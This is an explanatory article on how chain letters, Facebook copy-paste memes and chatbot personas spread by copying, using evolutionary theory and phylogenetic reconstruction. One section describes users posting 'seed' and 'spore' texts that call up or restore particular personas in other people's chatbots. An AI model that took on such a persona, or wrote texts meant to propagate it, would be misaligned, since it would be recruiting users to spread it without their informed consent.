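# Chain letters, memes and chatbot personas that prompt users to spread them

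## What it takes for a text to evolve by being copied

A chain letter asks each recipient to make copies and send them on. People circulated such letters by post and photocopier for much of the twentieth century, and the same request later appeared in emails and on social media. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that tunes, ideas and fashions also pass from person to person by copying, and that they evolve as a result. He called such an item a meme. Researchers tried to build a science called memetics on his proposal, but have since largely abandoned it. Since 2025 observers have described a newer case, in which chatbot users post short texts that bring up a particular character when someone else pastes them into a chat.

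The three cases differ in how the copying happens. In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (2003), Bennett, Li and Ma describe a luck letter that reached them in 33 versions between 1980 and 1995. The letter promises good fortune to those who pass it on and warns of mishap or death for those who do not. Nearly all the versions were faded photocopies of typed pages. The researchers suspect that recipients photocopied the letter until it became hard to read, and then someone retyped it and made mistakes.

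Some Facebook posts end by asking readers to copy and paste the text instead of pressing the share button. Notices in which users forbid the company to use their photographs are a well-known example. The share button only passes along the original post, whereas pasting creates a new one that the user can reword before publishing and that stays up if the first author deletes theirs.

The chatbot case comes mainly from Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong based on her reading of Reddit accounts. She describes users who believe they have "awakened" a character in ChatGPT and then post a "seed", a short text meant to call up a similar character in other people's chats. Some also keep a "spore", a longer stored record they can use to restore one particular character in a new chat or on another company's model.

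### Lewontin's conditions and an invented letter

Biologists often sum up evolution by natural selection in a short list of conditions, and the list they cite most comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, compares Lewontin's versions of 1970 and 1980. The later one has three parts:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
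2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Differences in reproduction: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

In the 1970 version, Lewontin required reproductive success itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, points out that this is stricter than necessary for selection. If tall people have more children in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage after that.

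In a hypothetical example, 200 chain letters are in circulation, and each asks for five copies. Half add "within four days" and half set no deadline. Thirty percent of the people who receive the deadline version comply, compared with 20 percent of those who receive the other. Each round of copies replaces the one before.

| Round | Letters with deadline | Letters without | Share with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
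| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 225 | 100 | 69% |
| 3 | about 338 | 100 | 77% |

A letter with a deadline produces 1.5 new letters on average, and one without produces 1. This average is the reproduction number, R. Selection depends on the ratio of the two values, not on whether either exceeds 1. If only 18 people in a hundred complied with the deadline version and 12 with the other, R would be 0.9 and 0.6. Both versions would die out, but the deadline version would still gain share at the same pace.

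A formula known as the Price equation, which Godfrey-Smith also discusses, separates the part that selection plays from the part that inheritance plays:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Each letter has a score Z, which is 1 if it has the deadline and 0 if it does not. The average score, Z̄, is therefore the share of letters with a deadline, and ΔZ̄ is the change in that share. The number of copies a letter yields, divided by the average number, is w, which in this example is 1.2 for letters with the deadline and 0.8 for the rest. The covariance term is positive when letters with higher scores tend to yield more copies. Here it is 0.1, which is the rise in the share from 50 to 60 per cent. The last term is the average change in score from parent to copy, weighted by w, and it is zero if everyone copies exactly.

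If one copy in ten loses the deadline or gains one by mistake, the last term becomes −0.02 and the share rises only to 58 per cent. If that error rate continues, the share levels off at about 76 per cent. If copyists ignore the original letter and toss a coin over whether to include a deadline, the last term becomes −0.1 and cancels the gain. Readers still respond more to deadlines, but without heredity the share stays where it was.

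Lewontin's third condition has a gap, since variants can leave different numbers of offspring by luck. Letters with a deadline, for example, might be copied more because they happened to reach an office with a free photocopier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* likewise notes that a difference in reproduction alone leaves open whether the variation caused it and whether a similar result would follow if the process ran again. Godfrey-Smith addresses this by requiring that variation in the trait be at least partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. This also excludes traits that spread only because they occur alongside others. If every letter with a deadline also promised money, and only the promise persuaded people, both features would spread but selection would have acted only on the promise. Running the process again would not reveal this, so one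 would have to send out letters that differ only in the deadline.

Counting copies can also miss a difference in speed. Suppose every letter yields two copies, but people pass on letters with a deadline after four days and letters without one after eight. After eight days, one letter with a deadline has become four, and one without has become two. Godfrey-Smith uses a similar case with dividing organisms to show that the 1980 conditions leave out something that is clearly natural selection. The omission matters for texts meant to be passed on quickly, and the right measure is copies per unit of time.

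### Replicators and reproducers

Dawkins explained evolution in terms of replicators. A replicator is anything that is copied and whose own features affect how many copies are made. His standard example is the gene, and he called the organism that carries genes their vehicle. Blackmore (2018), in *Gene and Meme*, defends extending the idea to culture and uses "that which is imitated" as the core definition of a meme. She reads Dawkins as claiming only that genes and memes are both replicators, though their copying mechanisms may be very different.

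A reproducer, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, is anything that gives rise to new things of its own kind, by its own powers or with help, so that each new thing has a parent or parents. Reproducers differ from replicators mainly in how closely offspring must resemble their parents. Replicators pass on their structure faithfully, though writers who use the term seldom say how faithfully. Godfrey-Smith argues that it is enough for selection if offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. Humans meet that standard even though no child is a copy of its mother or father, and a child has two parents while a replicator has one. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, an article on the same dispute in biology, describes the reproducer approach as less demanding and more generally useful than the replicator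 approach.

Which texts count as copies depends on whether the definition requires strict replication or only inherited resemblance. A photocopied chain letter meets both standards. A reader who retells the letter in her own words, keeping only the promise and the threat, has not replicated it in any strict sense. Her version is still the letter's offspring, provided its content comes from that letter and it resembles that letter more than others in circulation.

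Discussions of replicators also tend to attribute interests to them. Blackmore calls memes selfish, meaning that they spread whatever the consequences for their carriers. Godfrey-Smith distrusts such language, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised him for this in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name. Dennett argues that asking who benefits helps biologists find explanations, and that critics have not shown where it misleads them. The arithmetic of the invented letter does not depend on this dispute, because the deadline gains share when more readers act on it, whether or not the letter has aims.

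### Depending on someone else's machinery

Godfrey-Smith sorts reproducers into three types by where their copying machinery sits. The essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises the version in his 2009 book, and Godfrey-Smith (2015), *Reproduction, symbiosis, and the eukaryotic cell*, applies the division to the origin of complex cells. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, can reproduce by itself and has no parts that can do the same. A collective reproducer has parts that reproduce in their own right. The human body is one because, as *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* notes, muscle cells make more muscle cells and the body can also give rise to another body. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus, reproduces only by using machinery that is not its own. Godfrey-Smith presents these as idealised types with many cases in between. Mitochondria,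 the energy-producing structures in cells, descend from free-living bacteria and are now partway to being scaffolded reproducers.

A chain letter is an extreme case of scaffolded reproduction, because it cannot copy itself and every new letter depends on a reader with a pen, a typewriter or a photocopier.

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) argues that a thing can reproduce even when something else does the copying. This conflicts with the view of the philosopher of biology James Griesemer, who requires that parents contribute some of their own material to their offspring. The book's example is retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. A retrovirus causes the infected cell to copy the viral genes into the cell's own DNA. The cell later transcribes them back into RNA and makes the proteins for new virus particles. Apart from accidental recycling, no part of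 the new particle ever belonged to the old one. Yet small variations pass reliably from parent to offspring, and retroviruses evolve, often to the harm of their hosts. Selection requires that differences between parents reappear in their offspring, and the cell's machinery ensures this even though it is not part of the virus.

Dennett pressed the point with a thought experiment. A couple have their genomes sequenced, a computer program simulates the making and joining of sperm and egg, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg cell. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the child would be the couple's offspring despite the computer step, but he and Dennett still disagreed about whether this makes inheritance a transfer of information.

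Godfrey-Smith uses prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, to show a limit to what counts as reproduction. A prion makes existing proteins with the same chemical sequence adopt its folding, changing only their shape. Godfrey-Smith calls this "very dubious as a case of reproduction", since it looks more like transforming one thing than making another. The same doubt arises over chatbots, because a pasted text acts on a system that is already running and can already write in many voices.

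### What a chatbot persona is

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates the probability of each possible next word fragment. To write a reply, the chatbot software picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. The developer sets the weights during training, first by adjusting them until the model predicts a very large body of writing well, and then with further rounds that teach it to answer as an assistant. Ordinary chatting does not change the weights, so one conversation does not alter the model for the many others it serves.

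A prompt is the text that a user types or pastes in. The model bases its reply on everything in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. This includes the developer's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Text that falls outside the window no longer affects the reply. Chat memory software works around this limit by saving notes or passages from earlier conversations and inserting some of them into the context of a new one. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats on 10 April 2025, and Lopez reports that users credit the change with helping their characters persist.

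A persona is the character that a model plays in a conversation, with its name, voice and professed aims. It depends on the model's weights and the text now in the context rather than on a separate program, so it disappears in a blank chat and can return when memory or a pasted record restores enough of that text. Lopez suggests that the persona is the real agent and the model is its substrate. These mechanics do not settle that claim, and the rest of this account does not depend on it.

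The same mechanics explain why one seed can produce similar characters for strangers. If two people paste an identical text into fresh chats with the same model, the model starts from the same weights and nearly the same context, so it assigns nearly the same probabilities to the opening words. A text addressed to an ancient, newly awakened mind makes replies in that voice likely, because the training material contains a great deal of fiction and mystical writing with such voices. The two characters then diverge because the software picks words partly at random, each user replies differently, and memory may bring in traces of one user's earlier chats. Other companies' models were trained on much of the same writing, so a seed can also work on them, though less predictably. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half the attempts produced the right sort of persona, though these were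 informal trials that she judged by the feel of the replies.

### Copying, descent and selection

People who say that a text or persona "spreads like a virus" may be making any of three claims. The first is that someone copied it. Similarity alone does not show this, because similar things often arise independently. Lopez believes that an older model, ChatGPT 4o, produced spiral personas (her name for the family, after their most common theme) without any seed. So two users with near-identical characters may have no connection beyond using the same product.

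Copies may also fail to form lines of descent. Blackmore mentions film discs, which a factory presses in large numbers from one master. A scratch on one disc is not passed on to others, so changes cannot build up from one generation to the next. Facebook's share button has much the same effect. A seed that a thousand people paste from a single web page begins a lineage only when somebody posts the text again, perhaps with an alteration, and others copy that version.

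A lineage can change without selection, so change alone does not establish that selection occurred. In the luck letters, the names of people in the stories changed repeatedly as typists made spelling mistakes and others copied them. These mistakes help to trace which letters descend from which. But if people were no more likely to forward a letter because it read "Welsh" rather than "Walsh", the changes in the name were drift, which is random change in a trait that does not affect copying.

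A population can also change because some of its members disappear. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and treats it as a part of natural selection that is not sufficient on its own, since nothing has reproduced. Lopez notes that general-interest sections of Reddit shut down persona posts quickly, and that users often responded by founding their own sections. Persona posts would then be rare in the general sections and common in the new ones, largely because of moderation. To find out whether one seed is copied more than another, researchers would have to track the seeds and count how many new posts came from each.

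## How a chain letter gets its reader to copy it

A few years after Dawkins coined the word "meme", the writer Douglas Hofstadter used his *Scientific American* column to discuss sentences that promote their own copying, and readers sent in examples. *The Power of the Meme Meme* repeats some of them. The simplest, "Copy me!", gives a reader no reason to comply. Others added a curse on people who refused or three wishes for people who agreed. The most elaborate were chain letters, which many people have rewritten over the past century, adding reasons to copy them.

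### The parts of one letter

Goodenough and Dawkins (1994), in *The 'St Jude' mind virus*, printed in *Nature* a luck letter that Oliver Goodenough, a legal scholar, had received in Vermont that March. It is nicknamed "St Jude" after the saint named at the bottom. The full text is online in the Paper Chain Letter Archive as *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994). VanArsdale, the mathematician who built the archive, argues in *Chain Letter Evolution* (1998), a long history of the genre, that the main danger to any chain letter is that the recipient throws it away at once, so the first lines matter a great deal.

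The Vermont letter opens with the title "With Love All Things are Possible" and tells readers that someone has sent them luck. Readers who remember an older version with a different title may think this is a new letter and keep reading. Because the letter presents the luck as already delivered, readers who then have a good week may credit the letter and feel obliged to pass it on. "This is no joke" discourages them from laughing it off. "Send no money" distinguishes the letter from the pyramid scheme letters that people had learned to throw away.

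The letter claims to have been around the world, as almost all luck letters have in some form since 1910. Readers may take this as a sign that thousands of strangers have copied it. VanArsdale suggests that foreign names and places also helped, because immigrants could mistake the letter for one they knew from home. In the Vermont copy, the original "is in New England" but the chain "comes from Venezula", because somebody joined two letters together around 1973.

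The letter tells the reader to make 20 copies and get it out of the house within 96 hours. The deadline makes it harder to put the job off, and once it passes, a nervous reader can blame any misfortune on the letter. VanArsdale thinks some postcards from about 1912 spread well because people had written the date of the previous receipt on them, which reminded recipients that time was running out. They could forget an undated card until the deadline had passed and nothing had happened.

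Most of the remaining text consists of stories about named people. VanArsdale sorts such stories into five patterns.

| Pattern | In the Vermont letter | Readers it may persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Elliot, an officer, receives $40 million | People who have just had good luck |
| Comply, then win | Dias has his secretary send copies and wins a lottery | People waiting for a draw or a result |
| Lose | Fairchild throws the letter away and dies nine days later | People who feel they cannot risk bad luck, for instance because a relative is ill |
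| Win, then lose | Welch receives $7,775,000, fails to pass the letter on and loses his wife | People who have had good luck and sent nothing |
| Lose, then win | Dobbit forgets the letter, loses his job, sends 20 copies and gets a better one | People who missed the deadline and have had bad luck since |

Dobbit's story gives readers who have left the letter in a drawer for four days a reason to copy it after all. Dias's secretary gives readers with access to an office copier an example to follow.

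Some of the stories may be true. VanArsdale estimates that English-speaking adults threw away about 1.5 billion of these letters in disbelief over 25 years. At the American death rate, about 36,000 of those adults would have died on the ninth day by coincidence. In *This Is No Joke*, Burkardt (1994) compared the promises in a letter of the same type (cash, a better job and a new car) with its threats (lost money, a lost wife or life, a lost job, a death and car repairs), and wondered whether "blackmail" was a better name for it.

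These explanations rest on the wording of the letters and on a few interviews, since people who send chain letters are often reluctant to admit it. The archive offers firmer evidence of which wordings spread most.

### How one version replaced another

Texts that promise a reward for copying are very old. Scientific American's *Share This* mentions an ancient Egyptian book that offered readers a place on the boat of the god Ra if they copied one of its images. "Letters from Heaven", which named God or an angel as their author, circulated in Europe from at least the sixth century. They usually told the reader to "publish" them, without saying how many copies to make.

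Around 1905, English-language luck letters began to specify how many copies to make and by when. VanArsdale, who has collected over a thousand chain letters since 1973, identifies twelve types of luck letter that dominated American circulation one after another. Seven of these types show the main changes.

| Type | Years it dominated | Copies asked for | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Prayer | 1906–21 | usually 9 | A set number of copies, one a day |
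| Flanders | 1927–31 | 4 or 5 | Fewer copies, and a warning not to keep the letter |
| Prosperity | 1932–35 | 9, then 5 | Stories of named people winning and losing money |
| Flanders-Prosperity | 1939–40 | 5 | "Do not send money" |
| Luck by Mail | 1950–64 | 5 | Luck arrives by post; "this is not a joke" |
| Death20 | 1968–73 | 20 | A general who dies after failing to pass the letter on |
| Death-Lottery | 1977–2005 | 20 | Death20 joined to a South American lottery letter |

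Luck letters included the sentence "Do not send money" in response to the "Send-a-Dime" craze of 1935. The Send-a-Dime letter told recipients to mail a dime to the first person on a list and add their own names at the bottom. Copies flooded the mail, and luck letters looked much like them. VanArsdale thinks the sentence kept people from immediately throwing luck letters away along with the Send-a-Dime letters.

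The instruction to make 20 copies instead of 5 first appears in a letter posted in New Jersey in 1959, together with the story of the general. VanArsdale suspects that the first people to send 20 copies had secretaries, because the letter came in a hospital envelope and the last two senders on its list were apparently doctors. Xerox launched its first plain-paper copier only that year, so photocopiers cannot explain the increase.

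In 1979 somebody added a postscript ending in "It Works" to a single Death-Lottery letter. According to VanArsdale, all letters of the main line after 1983 descend from that copy. He estimates that about 1.3 million letters circulated each week between 1970 and 2000. At that volume, if readers had treated every version alike, chance would have taken many centuries to leave only one letter's descendants. Something about that letter must have favoured it, though it is harder to say what. The postscript also repeated the instruction not to send money, which VanArsdale thinks partly explains the letter's success.

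A story about a Californian woman's car repairs raises the same difficulty. It appeared around 1988, and within a year every letter with the "With Love" title carried it. In the story, the woman puts the faded letter aside, has a run of problems, finally retypes it and gets a new car. VanArsdale suggests that the story encouraged people to retype faded copies, which kept the letter legible. He compared the print quality of letters with and without the story to check this, but the result was inconclusive. He also allows that the story may work because cars often break down. A copyist had apparently misread "six days" as "51 days" in the tale of the lost wife. This mistake spread on letters that already had the car story, and perhaps did not help them spread.

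The archive is not a random sample, because newspapers printed more chain letters before 1960 and postcards survived because collectors wanted them. The order in which the types appeared is fairly certain, but the number of surviving letters is only a rough guide to how many letters people sent.

### How many readers have to comply

The reproduction number of a chain letter is the number of copies it asks for, n, multiplied by the share of recipients who comply, c:

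R = n × c

If a chain letter's quota is 20 copies, each letter replaces itself when one recipient in 20 complies, and the number of letters grows only when more do. The threshold is 11 per cent for a quota of nine copies and 25 per cent for four. Raising the quota from five copies to 20 produces more new letters as long as compliance stays above a quarter of its former level.

Suppose 1,000 letters are in circulation, each asking for 20 copies. If 4 per cent of recipients comply, the number of letters falls to 410 after four rounds. At 5 per cent it stays at 1,000, and at 6 per cent it rises to 2,074. VanArsdale's One-in-a-Hundred Rule states that one more willing reader per hundred makes the number of copies of a stable letter double roughly every month. He assumes that a round takes a week, based on letters to which recipients had kept adding the date, including one with 72 dates at an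 average interval of 7.0 days.

Burkardt argues that demanding many copies helps most at the start, when a lucky run of cooperative readers can carry a new letter past the stage at which most die out. This holds if people comply as readily with a demand for 20 copies as with one for five. If the larger demand lowers compliance in proportion, it slightly hurts the letter's chances, because the same growth then depends on fewer people sending more copies each, and chance plays a larger part. For example, if two letters both have an R of 1.2 and never run out of new readers, a first batch of 20 at 6 per cent compliance has about a 33 per cent chance of starting a lasting chain, while a first batch of five at 24 per cent has about a 38 per cent chance.

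Chain letters run out of new readers. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which letters reach people at random. One in ten first-time recipients sends 20 copies, and anyone who receives the letter again throws it away. R, the average number of new letters that each letter leads to, starts near 2.

| Round | Letters arriving | First-time recipients | New letters per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 488 | 1.95 |
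| 2 | 975 | 884 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1,768 | 1,398 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2,796 | 1,764 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 3,527 | 1,625 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 3,250 | 1,066 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 2,132 | 533 | 0.50 |

In round 5, each copy of the letter leads to fewer than one new copy on average, although more than half the town had never seen the letter when that round began. When it dies out, about 1,900 people have never received a copy.

Real luck letters lasted longer because people did not stay immune for life. VanArsdale estimates, from a few inquiries, that a typical American adult received more than 12 of them between 1970 and 2000. Immunity also carries over from one version to another, so a new version can wipe out an old one as well as outnumber it. In his example, ten of every 200 recipients each send 20 copies of the old version, just enough to keep it going. If one of those ten has recently complied with the new version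 and throws the old one away, 200 letters produce only 180 copies. The number of old letters then halves about every 46 days.

A chain letter that asks for 20 copies can circulate for decades while 19 in 20 recipients refuse to copy it, so its survival doesn't show that readers are helpless, though the phrase "mind virus" may suggest they are. Burkardt also compares chain letters to viruses. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, objects to Dawkins's wider use of the idea on similar grounds.

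Email removed the supply of readers who had not already seen the letter. VanArsdale (1995) predicted that paper luck letters would disappear within a few years, because millions of people were now seeing the text online first. His archive has 49 from 1995 to 1999 and five from 2000 to 2004. He collected his last one in 2008.

### Requests to copy on Facebook

Researchers never see most copies of a paper chain letter, but Facebook had a nearly complete record of its users' posts. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) used that record in *Information Evolution in Social Networks* to study texts that people copied into their own status updates between April 2009 and October 2011, before most people used the share button instead. Two of the four authors worked at Facebook. They searched for English-language posts containing words such as "copy", "paste" and "repost" and grouped similar texts together,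 which gave them 4,087 memes and more than 460 million posts. They assumed that each post was copied from the most similar version that one of the user's friends had posted earlier.

One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it for the rest of the day if they agreed. Users made more than 470,000 exact copies of one version. Across all versions, 11 per cent of copies introduced a change. Some people put "thinks that" at the front, so that the sentence followed on from their name. Others wrote that no one should be without a beer, or that no one should die because the government is involved with health care. Changing the text let the meme reach an audience that the original could not. On a scale of users' stated politics from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), people who posted health care versions averaged −0.87, those who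 posted beer versions 0.22 and those who posted versions about "Obamacare" 0.96.

The 11 per cent rate applies only to that meme. A handful of memes changed in more than half of their copies, usually because they included an instruction to add something, such as a child's birth weight. Across all the memes, the rate of change was almost unrelated to the total number of copies.

Some versions were far more popular than others, which could happen even if none were better at spreading. Adamic and colleagues compared the counts with the Yule process, a model in which every post is equally likely to yield another copy and a fixed share of copies contain a change. When changes are rare, a version has exactly y copies with probability 1/(y(y + 1)). Half of all versions then appear once, and one in a hundred appears 100 times or more, though none has an advantage. Of the 123 largest memes, 121 followed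 a curve of this general shape, and the researchers concluded that most changes did not affect copying.

Versions of a meme that contained "copy and paste this", "put this as your" or either of two similar phrases had on average more than 1.4 times as many copies as versions of the same meme without that exact wording. The ratio was 2.59 for "please post this as" and 2.84 for "paste if you agree". Some versions included a taunt that most readers would not copy the text but a better few would. These averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for versions overall. The taunt appeared in 144 memes. In 102 of them, the person who introduced it, or one of their friends, had already used it in another meme, so users were probably copying it from one text to another.

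These ratios compare one form of request with another, not a request with none, because nearly all the posts the search found contained one. The wording may not have caused the differences, either. Older versions have had more time to gather copies, so a phrase from an early version can look successful even if nobody responds to it. People who write "paste if you agree" may have more friends, or choose more appealing texts. The highest ratios were also picked from a great many phrases, and some will be high by chance. To find out whether a request increases copying, someone would have to show the same post, with and without the request, to users chosen at random.

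In the same study, only 4.36 per cent of posts of the "no one should" meme came from people who had posted it before, which fits the idea of immunity. Yet 93 per cent of the 61,979 users who posted a version that was not about health care had a friend who had posted a health care version. Adamic and colleagues infer that seeing the original makes people more willing to pass on a parody. That may be right, but the original was so common that many users who posted nothing must also have had such a friend, and the paper gives no figure for them.

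*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) adds that the study measured changes only by edit distance, the number of characters added or deleted to turn one version into another. By this measure, replacing "thinks" with "agrees" is a bigger change (10) than deleting "not" (3).

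## How the family trees of chain letters are reconstructed

Facebook recorded the order in which people posted a text, but nobody kept such a record for paper letters, so researchers have to compare the letters' wording to work out which descend from which. Biologists compare genes in the same way to build family trees, which they call phylogenies.

The comparison relies on shared mistakes. Two typists who copy the same letter independently will rarely make the same odd mistake, so two letters that contain it probably got it from a common ancestor. Bennett and colleagues wanted to know whether a computer program could work out the descent of their 33 luck letters. They also saw the letters as a way to test the methods biologists use on genes. Nobody witnessed the history of a gene, but anyone can read a chain letter and judge whether a proposed tree makes sense.

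### From 33 letters to a score for each pair

Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had collected the letters as a hobby. They average about 2,000 characters, roughly the length of a gene. Between them, they have 15 different titles, 25 names for the person who supposedly wrote the original, and 23 names for an office employee in one of the stories. The researchers left out four letters in French, one in Dutch and one in German, although these clearly shared an ancestor with the rest. They typed the English letters in lower case and ignored line breaks, dates and notes in the margin, so that each letter became a single string of characters.

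The researchers first tried multiple alignment, a common way to compare versions of a gene. A program writes the sequences one above another and adds gaps until as many characters as possible line up. It can only match passages that come in the same order, and somebody had moved sentences around in L12 and L26. The researchers dropped those two letters and tried again with the other 31. The program then grouped L6, L7 and L13 as close relatives only because all three are short. Short letters have less room for differences, so a plain count of differences makes them look alike.

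They then devised a measure based on file compression. A program such as zip makes a file smaller by finding repeated phrases and storing each of them once. If it compresses two letters together, it also saves space on every passage that the two have in common. Let C(x) be the compressed size of letter x, C(y) that of letter y, and C(xy) that of both together. Then:

relatedness = (C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)) / C(xy)

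The numerator is the space saved by compressing the two files together. Dividing it by C(xy) gives a proportion that is 0 for files with nothing in common and 1 for identical files. The sizes in this table are invented and given in bytes.

| Pair | C(x) | C(y) | C(xy) | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical letters | 800 | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |
| The same letter with two paragraphs swapped | 800 | 800 | 820 | 0.95 |
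| Two long letters with a few differences | 800 | 800 | 850 | 0.88 |
| Two short letters with just as many differences | 300 | 300 | 350 | 0.71 |
| Two letters that share some of their stories | 800 | 700 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| A luck letter and an unrelated text | 800 | 700 | 1,500 | 0.00 |

Swapping paragraphs adds little data, because the program only has to store the new order. A 50-byte difference lowers the score more for short letters than for long ones, which deals with the problem of L6, L7 and L13.

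The scores depend on the choice of compression program. An ideal one would shrink every file to its smallest possible size, called its Kolmogorov complexity, but mathematicians have proved that such a program would take essentially forever to run. Bennett and colleagues used GenCompress, a program built for DNA. Chen, Kwong and Li (1999) explain in *A Compression Algorithm for DNA Sequences and Its Applications in Genome Comparison* that it searches for approximate repeats. This suits chain letters, because a retyped paragraph with three typing errors is still nearly a repeat of the original.

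### From scores to a tree

Thirty-three letters make 528 pairs, and the next step is to find a tree in which closely related letters sit close together. There are too many possible trees to try them all. A formula in *Phylogeny*, a set of lecture slides that covers the study, gives about 1.8 × 10⁴² trees for 33 letters. According to the slides, the researchers used neighbour joining, which builds a tree by pairing two items at a time.

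The obvious rule would be to pair the two most similar letters first, but this can go wrong if typists have altered some letters much more than others. In an invented case, letters P and S come from one parent, and Q and R from another. Typists have hardly touched P and Q but have made many changes to R and S. The number of changes that separate each pair is:

| | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 7 | 6 |
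| Q | | 6 | 7 |
| R | | | 11 |

P and Q are the closest pair, but only because neither has changed much. They have different parents. Neighbour joining allows for this by also considering how far each letter is from all the others. With four letters, it is enough to take each way of splitting them into two pairs and add the distances within the pairs. PQ with RS gives 3 + 11 = 14, PR with QS also gives 14, and PS with QR gives 12. The smallest total belongs to the true pairs, PS and QR. This works if the distance between two letters equals the sum of the changes along the branches between them. Compression scores may not meet this condition.

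### What changed along the way

The finished tree places the main changes at six points.

| Point | Change |
|---|---|
| A | The letter promises luck only if the reader sends it out again |
| B | A new title, a Bible verse about asking in prayer |
| C | The title "With love all things are possible". "The Netherlands" becomes "New England" and "General Welch" becomes "Gene Welch" |
| D | An air force officer's windfall rises from $70,000 to $470,000, and "St. Jude" appears |
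| E | The Californian woman's car story appears, and Welch loses his wife after 51 days instead of six |
| F | A new title, which tells readers to kiss someone they love |

VanArsdale's history of chain letters raised the question of whether the "Kiss" or the "Love" title came first. The sums of money help to settle it. Welch receives $775,000 in the letters from before point C, $7,755,000 in the "Love" letters, and $7,755 in nearly all the "Kiss" letters. If "Love" came first, one typist added a 5 and another later left off three zeros. If "Kiss" came first, somebody added the 5 and dropped the zeros, and somebody else later put the zeros back. Bennett and colleagues prefer to put "Love" first because that order needs fewer changes. Biologists call this principle parsimony.

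Two changes at point C are linked. In the older letters, General Welch "lost his life", and the story goes on to something that happened "before his death". In the later ones, Gene Welch "lost his wife", and the event happened "before her death". Changing one letter turns "life" into "wife", but the next sentence would then make no sense unless "his" also became "her". Bennett and colleagues compare this to compensating mutations in genes, where two changes are each harmful alone but not together. The second change in the letters was probably deliberate, since a typist who noticed the error could correct it.

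Different parts of the letter also changed at very different rates. Unfamiliar names changed most. The man who appears as Dobbit in the Vermont letter is Babbit, Craduit, Daddian or Raditt in others. The misfortunes of people who broke the chain changed less, and the parts a letter needs to spread did not change at all. The researchers compare this to enzymes, in which the active site hardly changes while the rest changes more freely.

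The request may have stayed stable because readers threw away letters that garbled it, so only letters with the request intact were copied. Typists may also have corrected mistakes in the request because they understood it, whereas they had no way to know how to spell a name like Dadditt. Bennett and colleagues mention this second reason when they explain why the names vary so much. The 33 letters are not enough to tell which reason matters more, because a letter that nobody copied had little chance of reaching Bennett.

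### A letter with two parents

L28 does not fit the tree. It belongs with the St. Jude letters of point D and contains the car story, but it has the older wording in three places. Its officer receives $70,000, its general is "Gen. Welch", and it lacks the "51 days" mistake. Typists probably did not restore the old sum and rank by chance.

Bennett and colleagues considered whether the car story and the "51 days" mistake might have come before St. Jude and the $470,000. This is unlikely because L21 has St. Jude and the $470,000 but neither the car story nor the 51 days, so somebody would have had to delete the whole story and change 51 back to six. The researchers conclude that someone with two letters at hand combined them when writing L28, or possibly L21. Biologists call it horizontal transfer when material passes between lineages, so that one copy has more than one parent.

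L28 may lack "51 days" for a simpler reason. VanArsdale's account implies that the car story was already circulating before a copyist misread "six days". If so, L28 could descend from a letter that had the car story but not the misreading. This would not explain where L28 got the $70,000 and "Gen. Welch".

Typists may have restored older wording from memory, without a second letter to copy from. *Chain Letters Home Page* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 1999), the website where the texts were published, quotes a reader named Sonia John, who had received about three versions of the letter since the 1960s. When she showed the latest to a friend, he remembered an older version well enough to object that "Gene Wall" should be "General Walsh", and he declared the letter a fake.

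Horizontal transfer can put a branch in the wrong place. Bennett and colleagues describe a team in Rome that used a similar compression method on 52 translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The resulting family tree of languages was surprisingly good, but it put English next to French because English borrowed so many French words after the Norman Conquest.

### The root and the dates

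Neighbour joining produces a tree without a root, the position of the common ancestor. It can show that letters with prayers for titles lie on one side of point C and letters with the "Love" title on the other, but not which title replaced the other. Bennett and colleagues placed the root near L15 because it was one of the few letters with an early date. Only 14 of the 33 letters had dates, since Bennett had begun collecting them for fun and usually did not note the postmark or the day they arrived.

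Among those 14, L4 and L15 are the oldest, and both come before point C. L15 is weak evidence because the researchers had put the root next to it. L4 is better evidence, though its date rests on a note on the photocopy, which the Paper Chain Letter Archive gives as "College Station, Tx, 1980". An early date does not prove that a letter's wording is close to the ancestor's, since typists may already have altered it heavily.

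Two other findings support the choice of root. Names and titles vary most among the letters before point C. This fits an earlier period, when more people had to retype the letter because they had no access to a photocopier. The car story dates from about 1988 in the archive, which is consistent with its late position in the tree, at point E. The researchers found VanArsdale's work only after finishing their analysis, so his dates did not influence the tree.

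### Morrison's objection

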